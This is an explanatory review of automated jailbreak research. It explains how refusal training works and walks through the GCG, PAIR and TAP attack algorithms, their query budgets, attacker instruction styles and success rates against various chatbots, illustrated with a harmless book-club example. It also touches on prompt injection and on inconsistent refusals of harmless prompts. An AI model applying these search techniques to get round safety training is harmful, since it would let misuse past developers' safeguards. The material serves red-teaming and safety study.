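# Chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting as attack tools against aligned chatbots

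## Refusal, jailbreaks and step-by-step prompting

Companies train their chatbots to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or making a weapon. A *refusal* is a response that declines such a request, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the model to answer it anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, trying different wordings until one worked. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to automate much of this work. One model writes a prompt and sends it to the target model. If the target refuses, the first model reads the refusal and tries a different prompt.

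These automated attacks use two general techniques for getting better answers out of language models. *Chain-of-thought prompting* asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In *tree of thoughts*, a model proposes several partial solutions, scores them and continues from the best. Researchers devised both for arithmetic, puzzles and similar problems, not for security. They also work for finding a successful attack prompt, because there are many options to try at each step and some feedback after each attempt. Developers run the same searches on their own models to find weaknesses before release, which they call red teaming.

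### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from the internet. This text contains a substantial amount of objectionable material, which the raw model can reproduce (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). Developers then train the model further, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimisation uses such comparisons without training a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model compares the answers. When the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal, the model learns to refuse such requests.

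The refusals in the training data follow a fairly standard format. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides them into a short, formulaic statement of non-compliance and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. How often the finished model refuses depends on how many of these messages the developer includes. According to *Refusal Tokens* (2024), developers usually reach a desired refusal rate by training several models on different proportions of refusal messages. To avoid this repeated training, the paper proposes putting a special marker in front of the training responses, so that the developer can adjust the rate while the model is running. Both methods rely on training that changes the probabilities of words, rather than on a rule that checks requests against a list.

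In Llama and Gemma models studied in 2024, much of that change was at the start of the answer. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one based on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared versions of these models with and without safety training, token by token, on harmful requests. The versions differed most over the first few tokens, where the stock opening of a refusal goes. Forcing the versions without safety training to begin with such an opening closed much of the gap in safety.

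*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) turns the same regularity into a quick measurement. For each model it lists the set *S* of tokens that typically open a refusal, and adds up the probabilities that the model gives them as its next token:

P(refusal) = Σ pₜ, summed over the tokens t in *S*

This yields a number between 0 and 1 before the model generates any text. For the small model Gemma 2B, a set of one token was enough to separate harmful from harmless instructions.

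OpenAI moved away from this kind of refusal training with GPT-5, in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the older approach as training a model to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This works for openly malicious prompts but is brittle when a prompt obscures its purpose. *Safe-completion* training focuses on the output instead, rewarding answers that are helpful within safety limits. OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, of the same name, gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, who may be planning a celebration or building explosives. A model can often answer such a question safely in general terms. Many responses from newer models are therefore neither a refusal nor what an attacker wanted, and evaluators have to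 read the content to tell which they are closer to.

### Why the same request may or may not meet a refusal

A chatbot normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness; at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests twenty times to each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judging model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. On average, 24.9% of the requests drew more than one label, ranging from 18% to 28% between models.

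Some of that variation comes from the labelling. Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of requests changed label, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judging model. The rest is spread unevenly across types of request. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and 89.3% of them fell below Larsen's threshold, meaning that fewer than 16 of their 20 responses agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below it, so the randomness seems to matter most where it is unclear what the developer allows.

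Larger commercial models behave similarly on borderline questions. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took questions that six such models had refused once, excluding plainly harmful ones, and asked each four more times. Between 9 and 144 questions per model drew both refusals and other replies. In August 2026, Jordan also put sixty opinion questions about institutions to nine models, ten times each. Asked directly, Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time, its older Opus 4.8 answered 3.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol answered 58.8%. These figures show how far developers differ on identical wording, but they do not rank the models by general strictness, because Jordan had kept only questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused.

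A prompt's wording affects whether a model refuses it, separately from chance. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that look risky, and ran them all at temperature 0. Models accepted some prompts but refused close paraphrases of them. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested several wordings of questions about local businesses and professionals. Models never refused the version that asked for a list, but when the subject was doctors or nursing homes, they refused versions that asked for advice or whom to trust 64% to 84% of the time.

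The surrounding instructions also affect how a model responds to harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled these requests better on the company's website, where a *system prompt* (standing instructions that the user does not write) includes safety guidance, than through the programming interface without a system prompt.

An attacker therefore starts with a probability of refusal already below one and can try many wordings to lower it. In 2023 tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of harmful requests made without any attack and GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, while two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 never complied. Those models are long out of date, and Anthropic describes Opus 5's rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests as high. An attack's success rate still has to be compared with the model's compliance rate without the attack.

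### The attacker's problem

To take a harmless example in place of a dangerous request, suppose a book club runs a chatbot, the *target*, that discusses a certain novel and has instructions not to reveal the ending. Someone who wants the ending uses a second language model, the *attacker*, to write and revise prompts that might get it. A *judge*, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a third model, decides whether a reply has given the ending away. Each prompt that the target answers counts as one *query*. The example is simpler than a real attack because the book club's prohibition is in an instruction, whereas a developer's prohibitions are mostly trained into the model, but the attacker's task has the same form in both cases.

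Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the paper that introduced the PAIR method, state that task formally. Let P be a prompt and R = (r₁, r₂, …) the target's response, token by token. The target assigns each possible response a probability,

q(R | P) = q(r₁ | P) × q(r₂ | P, r₁) × q(r₃ | P, r₁, r₂) × …

and produces R by sampling from it. The problem is then to

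find P such that Judge(P, R) = 1, where R is sampled from q(· | P).

The judge returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) also includes the goal G in the formula, so that the judge compares the response with what the attacker was asked to obtain. The formula needs the goal because a response can be neither a refusal nor a jailbreak, as when the book-club chatbot describes the novel's cover but doesn't reveal the ending.

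Because R is random, the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on another. Let s(P) be the probability that Judge(P, R) = 1. A prompt with s(P) = 0.1 fails 90% of the time, but a search that stops at the first success may still report it as a jailbreak. Researchers usually reduce this problem by running the target at temperature 0, as Chao, Robey and colleagues do and as Mazeika and colleagues assume in their definition of a success rate. Larsen's results suggest that this removes most of the variation, but not all. It also tests the target under conditions that ordinary users may never encounter, since commercial chatbots often run at other settings.

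The formula requires only *black-box access*, the ability to send prompts and read answers without seeing inside the model. Every user of a public chatbot has this access. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), who introduced the branching method TAP in *Tree of Attacks*, conclude that keeping a model's details secret, as is common in the industry, does not prevent such attacks.

To measure how often an attack works, researchers need a standard list of goals, and three lists recur in this literature.

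- **AdvBench**, which Zou and colleagues built in 2023, has 500 harmful strings that an attacker must make the target reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions that the target must try to carry out. Most later work uses the instructions.
- **HarmBench**, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. They include copyright violations and requests that depend on a supplied context, and 100 of the 510 form a separate validation set for tuning.
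- **JailbreakBench** has 100 misuse behaviours in ten categories, each paired with a benign request on the same topic, so that a tester can also see whether a defence makes a model refuse too much.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues compiled JailbreakBench partly because many older sets contained duplicates or behaviours that no model could carry out. They still took 18% of their behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so good results on JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmBench are not fully independent of one another.

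### Meaningless strings and readable prompts

One way to solve the attacker's problem ignores the meaning of the prompt. *Greedy Coordinate Gradient*, or GCG, the method of Zou and colleagues, leaves the request as it stands and adds a string of tokens after it, 20 of them in the main experiments. The search tries to make the target begin its answer with a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. The quantity to minimise is

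loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + added string)

In each round, the program computes the gradient of this loss to estimate how much each possible replacement for each added token would lower it. It shortlists the 256 most promising replacements at each position, picks 512 single replacements at random from the shortlists, calculates the true loss for each, and keeps the best. After 500 rounds and 256,000 evaluations, the added text usually looks like gibberish.

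Targeting only the opening of the answer makes sense because safety training mainly affects the opening, and an answer that begins by agreeing tends to go on to comply. Zou and colleagues had the opening restate the request because a prompt that changed the subject could also produce a bare word of agreement.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can run GCG directly on a closed commercial model. An attacker can only find a string on open models and hope that it transfers. In 2023, at least one of a handful of strings found on open models worked on GPT-4 for 46.9% of 388 requests, and on Claude 2 for 2.1%. A later version of GPT-4 was much more resistant when Chao, Robey and colleagues tested it for the 2024 revision of their paper. Strings found on the open model Vicuna worked on it for 4% of requests, compared with 27% for readable prompts that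 PAIR had found on Vicuna. The two studies used different requests and different judges, so the newer model doesn't account for all of the drop.

The other way is to use readable prompts, which are ordinary text and work through their meaning. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that this makes them the more serious threat, because a simple filter can detect gibberish by measuring how improbable a text is, but will let normal prose through. Readable prompts also need far fewer queries, typically dozens. Even Zou and colleagues found rewording effective. One of them took the requests on which GCG had failed against GPT-3.5, spent up to thirty seconds adjusting the readable part of each, and got nearly all of them through. GPT-3.5 is weak by present standards, but Anonto and colleagues show that models are still sensitive to paraphrase.

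Readable prompts are hard to improve because there is no gradient to follow. A person or a model has to read a failed prompt, guess why it failed and write a better one. Step-by-step methods are used for this process.

### Chain of thought and tree of thoughts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in natural language, that lead to the final output. Their arithmetic prompts usually contained eight worked problems, each with its reasoning written out before the answer, and the model imitated this format on a new problem. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt's examples contained only questions and answers. When the examples also included reasoning, it wrote that 23 −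 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The paper also tested what produces the gain. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, which gave it extra computation but no content, it did about as well as with no steps. The same happened when the reasoning came after the answer. So the steps seem to help because the model writes them in words and can build on them before it answers. These results come from 2022 models, and the benefit then appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Users soon found that they could skip the worked examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a plain instruction to think step by step has the same effect. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which produce long reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it.

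In a chain of thought, an error in an early step carries into every later step. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the model keep several partial solutions open. Someone applying the method has to choose how to divide the problem into steps, how the model generates candidates for the next step, how it scores them, and which search procedure to use.

The best-known test of tree-of-thought prompting is the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one possible first step is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. Another is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model scores both positions and should drop the first, because 10, 13 and 13 can't make 24. From the second, it can reach 24 with 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24. A single chain that started with 4 + 9 could not have reached 24. In May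 2023, GPT-4 solved 4% of the test puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with the tree. The size of that gap is specific to a model without trained reasoning, since reasoning models can try and abandon partial solutions within one long chain.

### Where the reasoning takes place

Reasoning by the attacker, a search organised as a tree, and reasoning by the target are separate things, though descriptions of jailbreak research often conflate them. Evidence about one is of little use for judging the others.

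The attacker's reasoning takes place in the model that writes the prompts. Chao, Robey and colleagues, and Mehrotra and colleagues, both require this model to write an assessment of its progress along with each new prompt. In the book-club example, the assessment might be that the last question mentioned the final chapter outright and that a less direct one may work better. The target receives only the finished prompt, not the assessment.

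In a tree-shaped search, a program outside the models gets several versions of a prompt from the attacker model, has them scored, discards some and continues from the rest. It could do this even if the attacker wrote no reasoning. The search also resembles tree-of-thought prompting on the Game of 24 less closely than the names suggest. In that game, a branch is an unfinished solution whose value the model has to estimate, whereas each branch of an attack is a complete prompt that the program can test by sending it to the target, which uses one query.

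Reasoning by the model under attack may help the defender. OpenAI, introducing a training method called deliberative alignment, shows a sample from its reasoning model o1 in which a user encodes a disallowed request and adds instructions meant to encourage an answer. In its reasoning, the model decodes the request, identifies the trick, works through the relevant safety policies and declines. This is a single example chosen by OpenAI, and the prompt did not adapt to the refusal. An automated attacker would revise its prompt after the refusal and try again, either along a single line, as in PAIR, or along several branches at once, as in TAP.

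## Refining one prompt at a time: the PAIR method

PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. Chao and colleagues took the idea from social engineering, in which one person talks another into doing something they should not. The method needs only black-box access to the attacker and target models, and neither model needs special training.

### The four steps

1. **Generate.** The attacker model, whose standing instructions describe the task and the goal, writes a prompt P.
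2. **Query.** The program sends P to the target, which produces a response R.
3. **Score.** A judge examines P and R and returns a score S.
4. **Revise.** If S does not count as a success, the program adds P, R and S to a record of the attempts so far and gives the record to the attacker, which writes a new prompt.

The program repeats these steps until it finds a jailbreak or reaches a maximum of K rounds. If C is the record, which starts out empty, each round runs as follows:

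P ~ attacker(C)  
R ~ target(P)  
S = Judge(P, R)  
C ← C + [P, R, S]

Only the attacker receives C. When it writes its third prompt, its context includes the first two, with their responses and scores. The target receives only P, as the first message of a new conversation, so it can't take into account that the same user has just asked for the same thing in two other ways.

In every round after the first, the attacker writes a few sentences that interpret the last response and propose a change, then writes the new prompt. Leaving out this assessment lowered PAIR's success rate by a few percentage points in the paper's own test.

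Two rounds on the book-club chatbot might go like this. The judge scores each response from 1, a refusal, to 10, a full account of the novel's ending. Only a 10 counts as a success. In round one, the attacker has no earlier attempts to assess. P₁ is a plain question about the ending, R₁ is a refusal, and S₁ = 1. In round two, the attacker notes that P₁ named the ending outright and that a question about an earlier part of the book may get further. P₂ asks about one character. R₂ discusses her and mentions that her situation changes in the last chapter, without saying how, and the judge gives it a 4. A third round would begin with both attempts on record and a reason to prefer the second. If R₂ had been another refusal with a score of 1, the record would show only that two wordings had failed.

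### Parallel lines

An attacker that starts with a poor idea may use all K rounds on variations of it. PAIR therefore runs N separate streams of attempts, each with its own record and no information from the others. A search uses at most N × K queries, and usually fewer because it stops when it succeeds.

Chao and colleagues chose 30 lines of three rounds, or at most 90 queries. The same limit would allow one line of 90 rounds, or 90 lines of one round with no refinement. Long lines might suit goals that need many small improvements, while many short ones cover a wider range of ideas.

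To widen the range further, the paper uses three versions of the attacker's instructions, built around role-playing, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. When the target was the open model Vicuna, the role-playing version alone found 82 of the 88 successes, and the authority version was typically the weakest. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested another attacker on two other small targets, and the authority version did best on both. The best instructions therefore seem to depend on the models involved.

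### Results in 2024 and since

The main experiment in the 2024 revision of the paper used the 100 misuse requests of JailbreakBench, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker. PAIR succeeded on 88% of them against Vicuna, 73% against Google's Gemini-Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% against Meta's Llama-2 and none against Anthropic's Claude 2. Chao and colleagues attribute these low rates to the extensive safety training of those two models.

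Successful searches were short, averaging 10 queries against Vicuna, which took about half a minute and cost about three US cents. In an additional experiment on 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker, the average was 11.9 queries against Vicuna itself, 16.6 against GPT-4 and 33.8 against Llama-2. These averages exclude failures, each of which used up the whole query budget. The reported average for Claude 2 was 17.7 queries, but PAIR succeeded on only 6% of the requests, so that average covers just three of the 50 searches. Counting the queries spent on the other 47, each success took hundreds of queries.

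The prompts also worked on other models. Those found on Vicuna transferred better than GCG's meaningless strings to every model tested except GPT-3.5, and those found on GPT-4 worked well on Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The paper's explanation is that readable prompts exploit weaknesses in how a model handles meaning, and that models trained on similar data share these weaknesses. Attacking the target directly still worked better, with PAIR achieving a 48% success rate on GPT-4, compared with 27% for prompts transferred from Vicuna.

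The success rate varied considerably with the choice of attacker. Against Vicuna, Mixtral reached 88%, Vicuna 78% and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three, only 69%. The authors suspect that safety training and trouble keeping to the required output format held GPT-3.5 back.

All of these models are now obsolete. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR and three other attacks on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, after removing the attackers' safety training so that they would not refuse. The 29 targets included reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. The study measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Average success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score. Success against a given target dropped quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker, and stayed below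 about 20% where that gap was widest.

Llama-2 and one early Llama 3 model resisted attacks far better than their capability would predict, an advantage that later Llama releases lost. PAIR's 4% success rate against Llama-2 therefore probably reflects unusually heavy safety training rather than a general limit of the method. The 20% figure is not a limit either, because the attackers in the study were open models well behind those available in late 2026.

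Researchers still use PAIR, mostly as a medium-strength tool. In November 2026, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* chose it for that reason. The study's prompts had failed when sent to the targets as first written, so the researchers refined them with PAIR. They describe elaborate systems of several cooperating models as stronger.

### Returns from longer lines

PAIR seems to depend less on repeated revision than the word "iterative" in its name suggests. Chao and colleagues tested lines of up to twelve rounds, with Mixtral attacking Vicuna. Successes were most likely in the first or second round, and returns diminished after that. In lines of more than 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. Chao and colleagues therefore chose to run many short lines, in which the attacker revises a prompt at most twice.

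Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, found much the same on a harder target, Llama-2. When they extended PAIR to fifteen rounds, it found only two more successes after the third round, and the prompts drifted away from the original request. They blame the feedback, because a judge that reports only success or failure gives the attacker no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Their own method ranks prompts by a loss like GCG's, and it kept finding jailbreaks as the rounds continued. More rounds of refinement can therefore help when the feedback is fine-grained enough. However, that loss requires the target's token probabilities, which a user who sees only text does not have.

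Falling returns don't prove that revision is useless, because plain repetition would produce them too. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the share of lines that first succeed in round k would be

p × (1 − p)^(k−1)

The number of new successes falls with every round, even though the fifth attempt is as good as the first. Requests also differ in difficulty. The easy ones succeed early, so the later rounds contain mostly hard ones, which makes the later prompts look worse than they are.

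### Refinement or repeated sampling

Refinement can't explain a success in the first round, because the attacker has not yet seen a response. In a full search of 30 lines, 30 of the 90 queries are first attempts. The other 60 are revisions, but a success among them could also come from having more attempts.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of an attempt that succeeds 1% of the time, which would succeed at least once in 90 attempts about 60% of the time. They also sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2 100 times each, without any attack. None of the requests succeeded when asked once, but with 100 tries, half of them drew at least one response that the judging model counted as a success. By the same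 judge, a small version of PAIR with three lines of three rounds succeeded on 8%. A success rate from a large search is therefore little evidence of what refinement contributes unless someone has also measured what the same number of plain attempts would achieve. The result does not show that repetition beats PAIR, because PAIR had only nine responses per request against 100, and some of the responses to the repeated requests were incoherent or off the subject.

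*Best-of-N* attacks resubmit a request with random surface changes, thousands of times if necessary, and ignore the responses until one succeeds. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted the success rate after N attempts with the curve −log(success rate) = a × N^(−b), where a and b are constants for each model. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the data do not follow a clean power law, which matters when extrapolating from a small test to a large one.

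Resending the same prompt would help PAIR little, because Chao and colleagues ran the target at temperature 0. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a count of attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, through random variation either in the prompts or in the target and its defences. In PAIR the variation comes from the attacker, which can write many different opening prompts from the same instructions. A fair test of revising a failed prompt therefore compares it with having the attacker write a new one.

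Results from Maple and colleagues allow a rough version of that comparison. They ran PAIR as a single line on 100 HarmBench requests, using one, two and three rounds for each of the three versions of the attacker's instructions. The table below shows their average success rates beside the rates the formula would give if every round repeated the first.

| Target | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
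| Mistral-7B, measured | 20.0% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B, repetition at most | 20.0% | 36.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, measured | 31.3% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, repetition at most | 31.3% | 52.8% | 67.6% |

The formula gives a maximum because requests differ in difficulty. If half of them always succeeded and half never did, the average chance would be 50%, but repetition would never raise the success rate above 50%. On Mistral-7B the measured rate is ten points above the maximum after three rounds, so the later prompts seem to have been better than the first. On Qwen3-0.6B it is about equal to the maximum. Refinement may still have helped there, since real repetition would probably fall short of the maximum, but the data can't show by how much.

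A comparison using equal numbers of queries supports this. Three queries allow either one opening prompt from each version of the instructions or three rounds with a single version. On Mistral-7B, the three opening prompts together succeeded on 48% of requests, compared with an average of 59% for three rounds. On Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 66% and 66.7%. The attacker and both targets were small models, and a more capable attacker might make better use of refusals to improve its prompts.

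In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) suspected that attacks like PAIR owed their success more to the extra samples taken along the way than to better prompts. They saved the prompt from every step of five attacks on four open models, drew many responses to each at temperature 0.7, and compared each prompt's success rate over 50 responses with that of the first prompt. Because this holds the number of attempts constant, any rise has to come from the prompt. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts as they went on. This partly supports the suspicion, since PAIR's revisions improve the prompt only modestly. The largest of the four models had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers note that they have not checked whether the result holds for larger ones.

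What the attacker learns from is less clear. Panfilov and colleagues kept PAIR's attacker fixed and swapped the judge for stronger and weaker ones. The share of requests with at least one success among 25 prompts hardly changed. A better judge only helped pick the best prompt afterwards. If the scores guided the revisions much, more accurate scores should have led to better prompts. Any useful guidance probably comes from the text of the target's responses.

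The most direct test of feedback comes from a neighbouring problem called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *CoER* (2026) gave a trained attacker up to three attempts per task against the open model Qwen3.5-9B and varied what it could see of earlier attempts. The attacker succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases with the full history and 29.57% with no feedback. When it was given the history of a different task, its success rate was only 2.78 points lower than with the full history. Most of the benefit remained even when the feedback was about something else, which suggests that diagnosing the particular failure accounts for a small part of it. However, this attacker was trained to work with a history, unlike PAIR's, which relies only on its instructions, and that training alone may explain why it did worse without one.

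Results are similar for attacks that unfold over a whole conversation. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) swapped components among five such attacks under fixed budgets. The component that writes the prompts accounted for most of the differences in success, while the one that repairs failed prompts brought moderate gains. Repeated random runs of one fixed strategy eventually did about as well as a set of strategies planned to be different. However, the benchmark separates writing from repairing slightly differently than PAIR does. The two strongest attacks adapted each new prompt to the conversation so far, which the benchmark counts as writing.

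The value of a modest improvement depends on what limits the attacker. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one step of PAIR, with a 13-billion-parameter attacker and an 8-billion-parameter target, takes about 35 times as much computation as drawing one more response from the target. If computation is the limit, much of it is better used to draw more responses to the same prompt. Adding this repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computation. On a commercial service that limits the number of queries, a revised prompt and a repeated one each use one query, so even a slightly better prompt is worth the extra computation.

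## Branching and pruning: the TAP method

PAIR runs many short lines that share no information. Mehrotra and colleagues found two weaknesses in this design. First, every line starts with an empty record, so the attacker receives the same request twenty or more times, and many of its opening prompts use nearly identical ideas. Second, most of the prompts it wrote were off-topic, meaning they no longer asked for what the search was meant to obtain. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), published in December 2023, addresses both problems by revising each prompt in several ways and dropping the off-topic versions before they reach the target.

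### One round of TAP

Besides the attacker and the target, TAP uses a model that the paper calls the evaluator, which acts as the judge and checks whether each new prompt is still a request for the goal. Three numbers set the size of the search. The *branching factor* b is the number of revisions of each prompt, the *width* w is the maximum number of prompts kept after a round, and the *depth* d is the maximum number of rounds. Each round has four steps.

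1. **Branch.** For each prompt that survived the last round, the attacker reads the record of attempts that led to it and writes b new versions. As in PAIR, it writes an assessment before each one. In the first round it has only the goal.
2. **Remove off-topic prompts.** The evaluator compares each new prompt with the goal, and TAP deletes any that ask for something else. The target never receives these prompts, so they use no queries.
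3. **Query and score.** TAP sends each remaining prompt to the target, and the evaluator scores the response from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. **Remove low scores.** If more than w prompts are left, TAP keeps the w with the highest scores and breaks ties arbitrarily.

With G for the goal and C for the record of one branch, a round runs as follows:

P₁, …, P_b ~ attacker(C), for each surviving prompt  
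delete Pᵢ if OffTopic(Pᵢ, G) = 1  
R ~ target(P), S = Judge(R, G), for each prompt P that remains  
C ← C + [P, R, S]  
keep the w prompts with the highest S

With b = 1 and no deletions, this is a single line of PAIR.

### A small tree

Suppose someone runs TAP on the book-club chatbot with b = 3 and w = 2. The table shows two rounds with invented scores. As before, a score of 10 would mean the chatbot had given away the novel's ending.

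| Round | Prompt | Subject of the prompt | On topic? | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | the ending | yes | 1 | yes |
| 1 | B | what becomes of one character | yes | 3 | yes |
| 1 | C | the author's childhood | no | not sent | no |
| 2 | A1, from A | the last chapter | yes | 1 | no |
| 2 | A2, from A | the cover design | no | not sent | no |
| 2 | A3, from A | the setting of the last scene | yes | 4 | yes |
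| 2 | B1, from B | the character's final decision | yes | 6 | yes |
| 2 | B2, from B | where she is on the last page | yes | 3 | no |
| 2 | B3, from B | the cast of the film version | no | not sent | no |

In the third round, the attacker writes three versions each of A3 and B1. If two of the six are off-topic and the second prompt sent to the chatbot scores 10, the search stops. The attacker has then written fifteen prompts, but the chatbot has answered only eight (2 + 4 + 2 across the three rounds).

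TAP kept prompt A after the first round, despite its lowest possible score, because the width allowed it, and one of A's revisions then did better than B2. With a width of 1, TAP would have dropped A and never written A3. The branches also stay separate. When the attacker revises A3, its record contains A and A3 with their responses and scores, but nothing about B1, which came closer to the goal. Mehrotra and colleagues chose this design so that the attacker could pursue unrelated ideas in different branches.

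### The largest possible search

The paper's experiments used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. The first round produces 4 prompts and the second produces 4 × 4 = 16. TAP keeps at most 10 of those, so the third round and each of the seven after it produce at most 10 × 4 = 40. If no prompt is off-topic and none succeeds, the number of queries is

4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340

The paper gives a looser limit of w × b × d = 400, which treats every round as if it started with ten prompts.

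Removing off-topic prompts considerably lowers the number of prompts the target answers. Mehrotra and colleagues observed that about half of the prompts in each round were off-topic. At that rate, the target answers 2, 4, 8 and 16 prompts in the first four rounds and 20 in each of the other six, for a total of 150.

These figures count only queries to the target. Each new prompt also requires one call to the attacker and one to the evaluator for the off-topic check, and each response requires another evaluator call for the score. A defender who monitors the target sees only part of this activity. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, a search cost less than three US dollars per request on each of the commercial models tested.

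### Tree of thoughts and beam search

The December 2023 version of the paper described branching as tree-of-thought reasoning. The final version states that tree of thoughts is "not directly applicable" because writing a jailbreak does not break down into individual steps. It still describes TAP's branching and pruning as a form of the method adapted to jailbreaking.

TAP has counterparts for every part of tree of thoughts except the division into steps. In the Game of 24, a position two moves deep is closer to a finished solution than one a single move deep. In TAP, a prompt's depth only shows how many times the attacker has revised it, and a prompt from the first round may succeed when its descendants fail.

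*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) describes TAP as a beam search over prompts, which is more exact. Beam search extends a fixed number of candidates in several ways, keeps the best results, and repeats. It takes less computation than exploring a whole tree, but it can't return to a candidate that it has dropped. TAP has the same limitation. It also compares only the newest prompts with each other, so a prompt that scored 7 is replaced by its own revisions even if they all score 2. The earlier prompt stays in the record that the attacker reads, but TAP doesn't go back to it and try four other revisions.

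TAP scores each prompt by sending it to the target chatbot and having another model rate the answer. An ordinary beam search that builds a sentence word by word needs neither step, because it gets the probability of each extension from its own model. TAP's off-topic check exists partly to reduce the number of queries and ratings.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on the 50 AdvBench requests that Chao and colleagues had selected. Both methods used Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows four of the nine targets, all of them now obsolete. The averages include failed searches.

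| Target | TAP success | TAP mean queries | PAIR success | PAIR mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

TAP succeeded more often on every target, and it also used fewer queries on both GPT models. It hardly helped against Llama-2, where GCG, which had access to the model's weights, had succeeded on 54% of the requests.

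The two methods did not have the same maximum number of queries. PAIR never succeeded on Llama-2, so every search there ran to its limit, and the average of exactly 60.0 shows what that limit was. It matches the first version of the PAIR paper, in which Chao and colleagues ran 20 lines of three rounds. The Claude 3 Opus figures fit as well. If the 38 failed searches used 60 queries each, the 12 successful ones used about 39 on average. (PAIR's entry for Gemini-Pro does not fit. It gives a success rate of 81%, which is not a whole number of 50 requests, and an average of 11.3 queries, which is less than the failures alone would account for.)

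TAP could send the target up to 340 queries, or about 150 if half of its prompts were removed as off-topic. Even 150 is two and a half times PAIR's limit of 60, although Mehrotra and colleagues described the two limits as close in that case. How much the larger limit matters depends on the target. On Claude 3 Opus, the average TAP search used almost twice as many queries as PAIR was allowed, so some of TAP's 36-point lead may come from the extra queries. On GPT-4o, the average was only 16.2, so at most 13 of the 50 searches could have exceeded 60. On Llama-2, both methods used about the same number of queries and nearly always failed. A direct comparison would need TAP's success rate after 60 queries, which the paper does not report.

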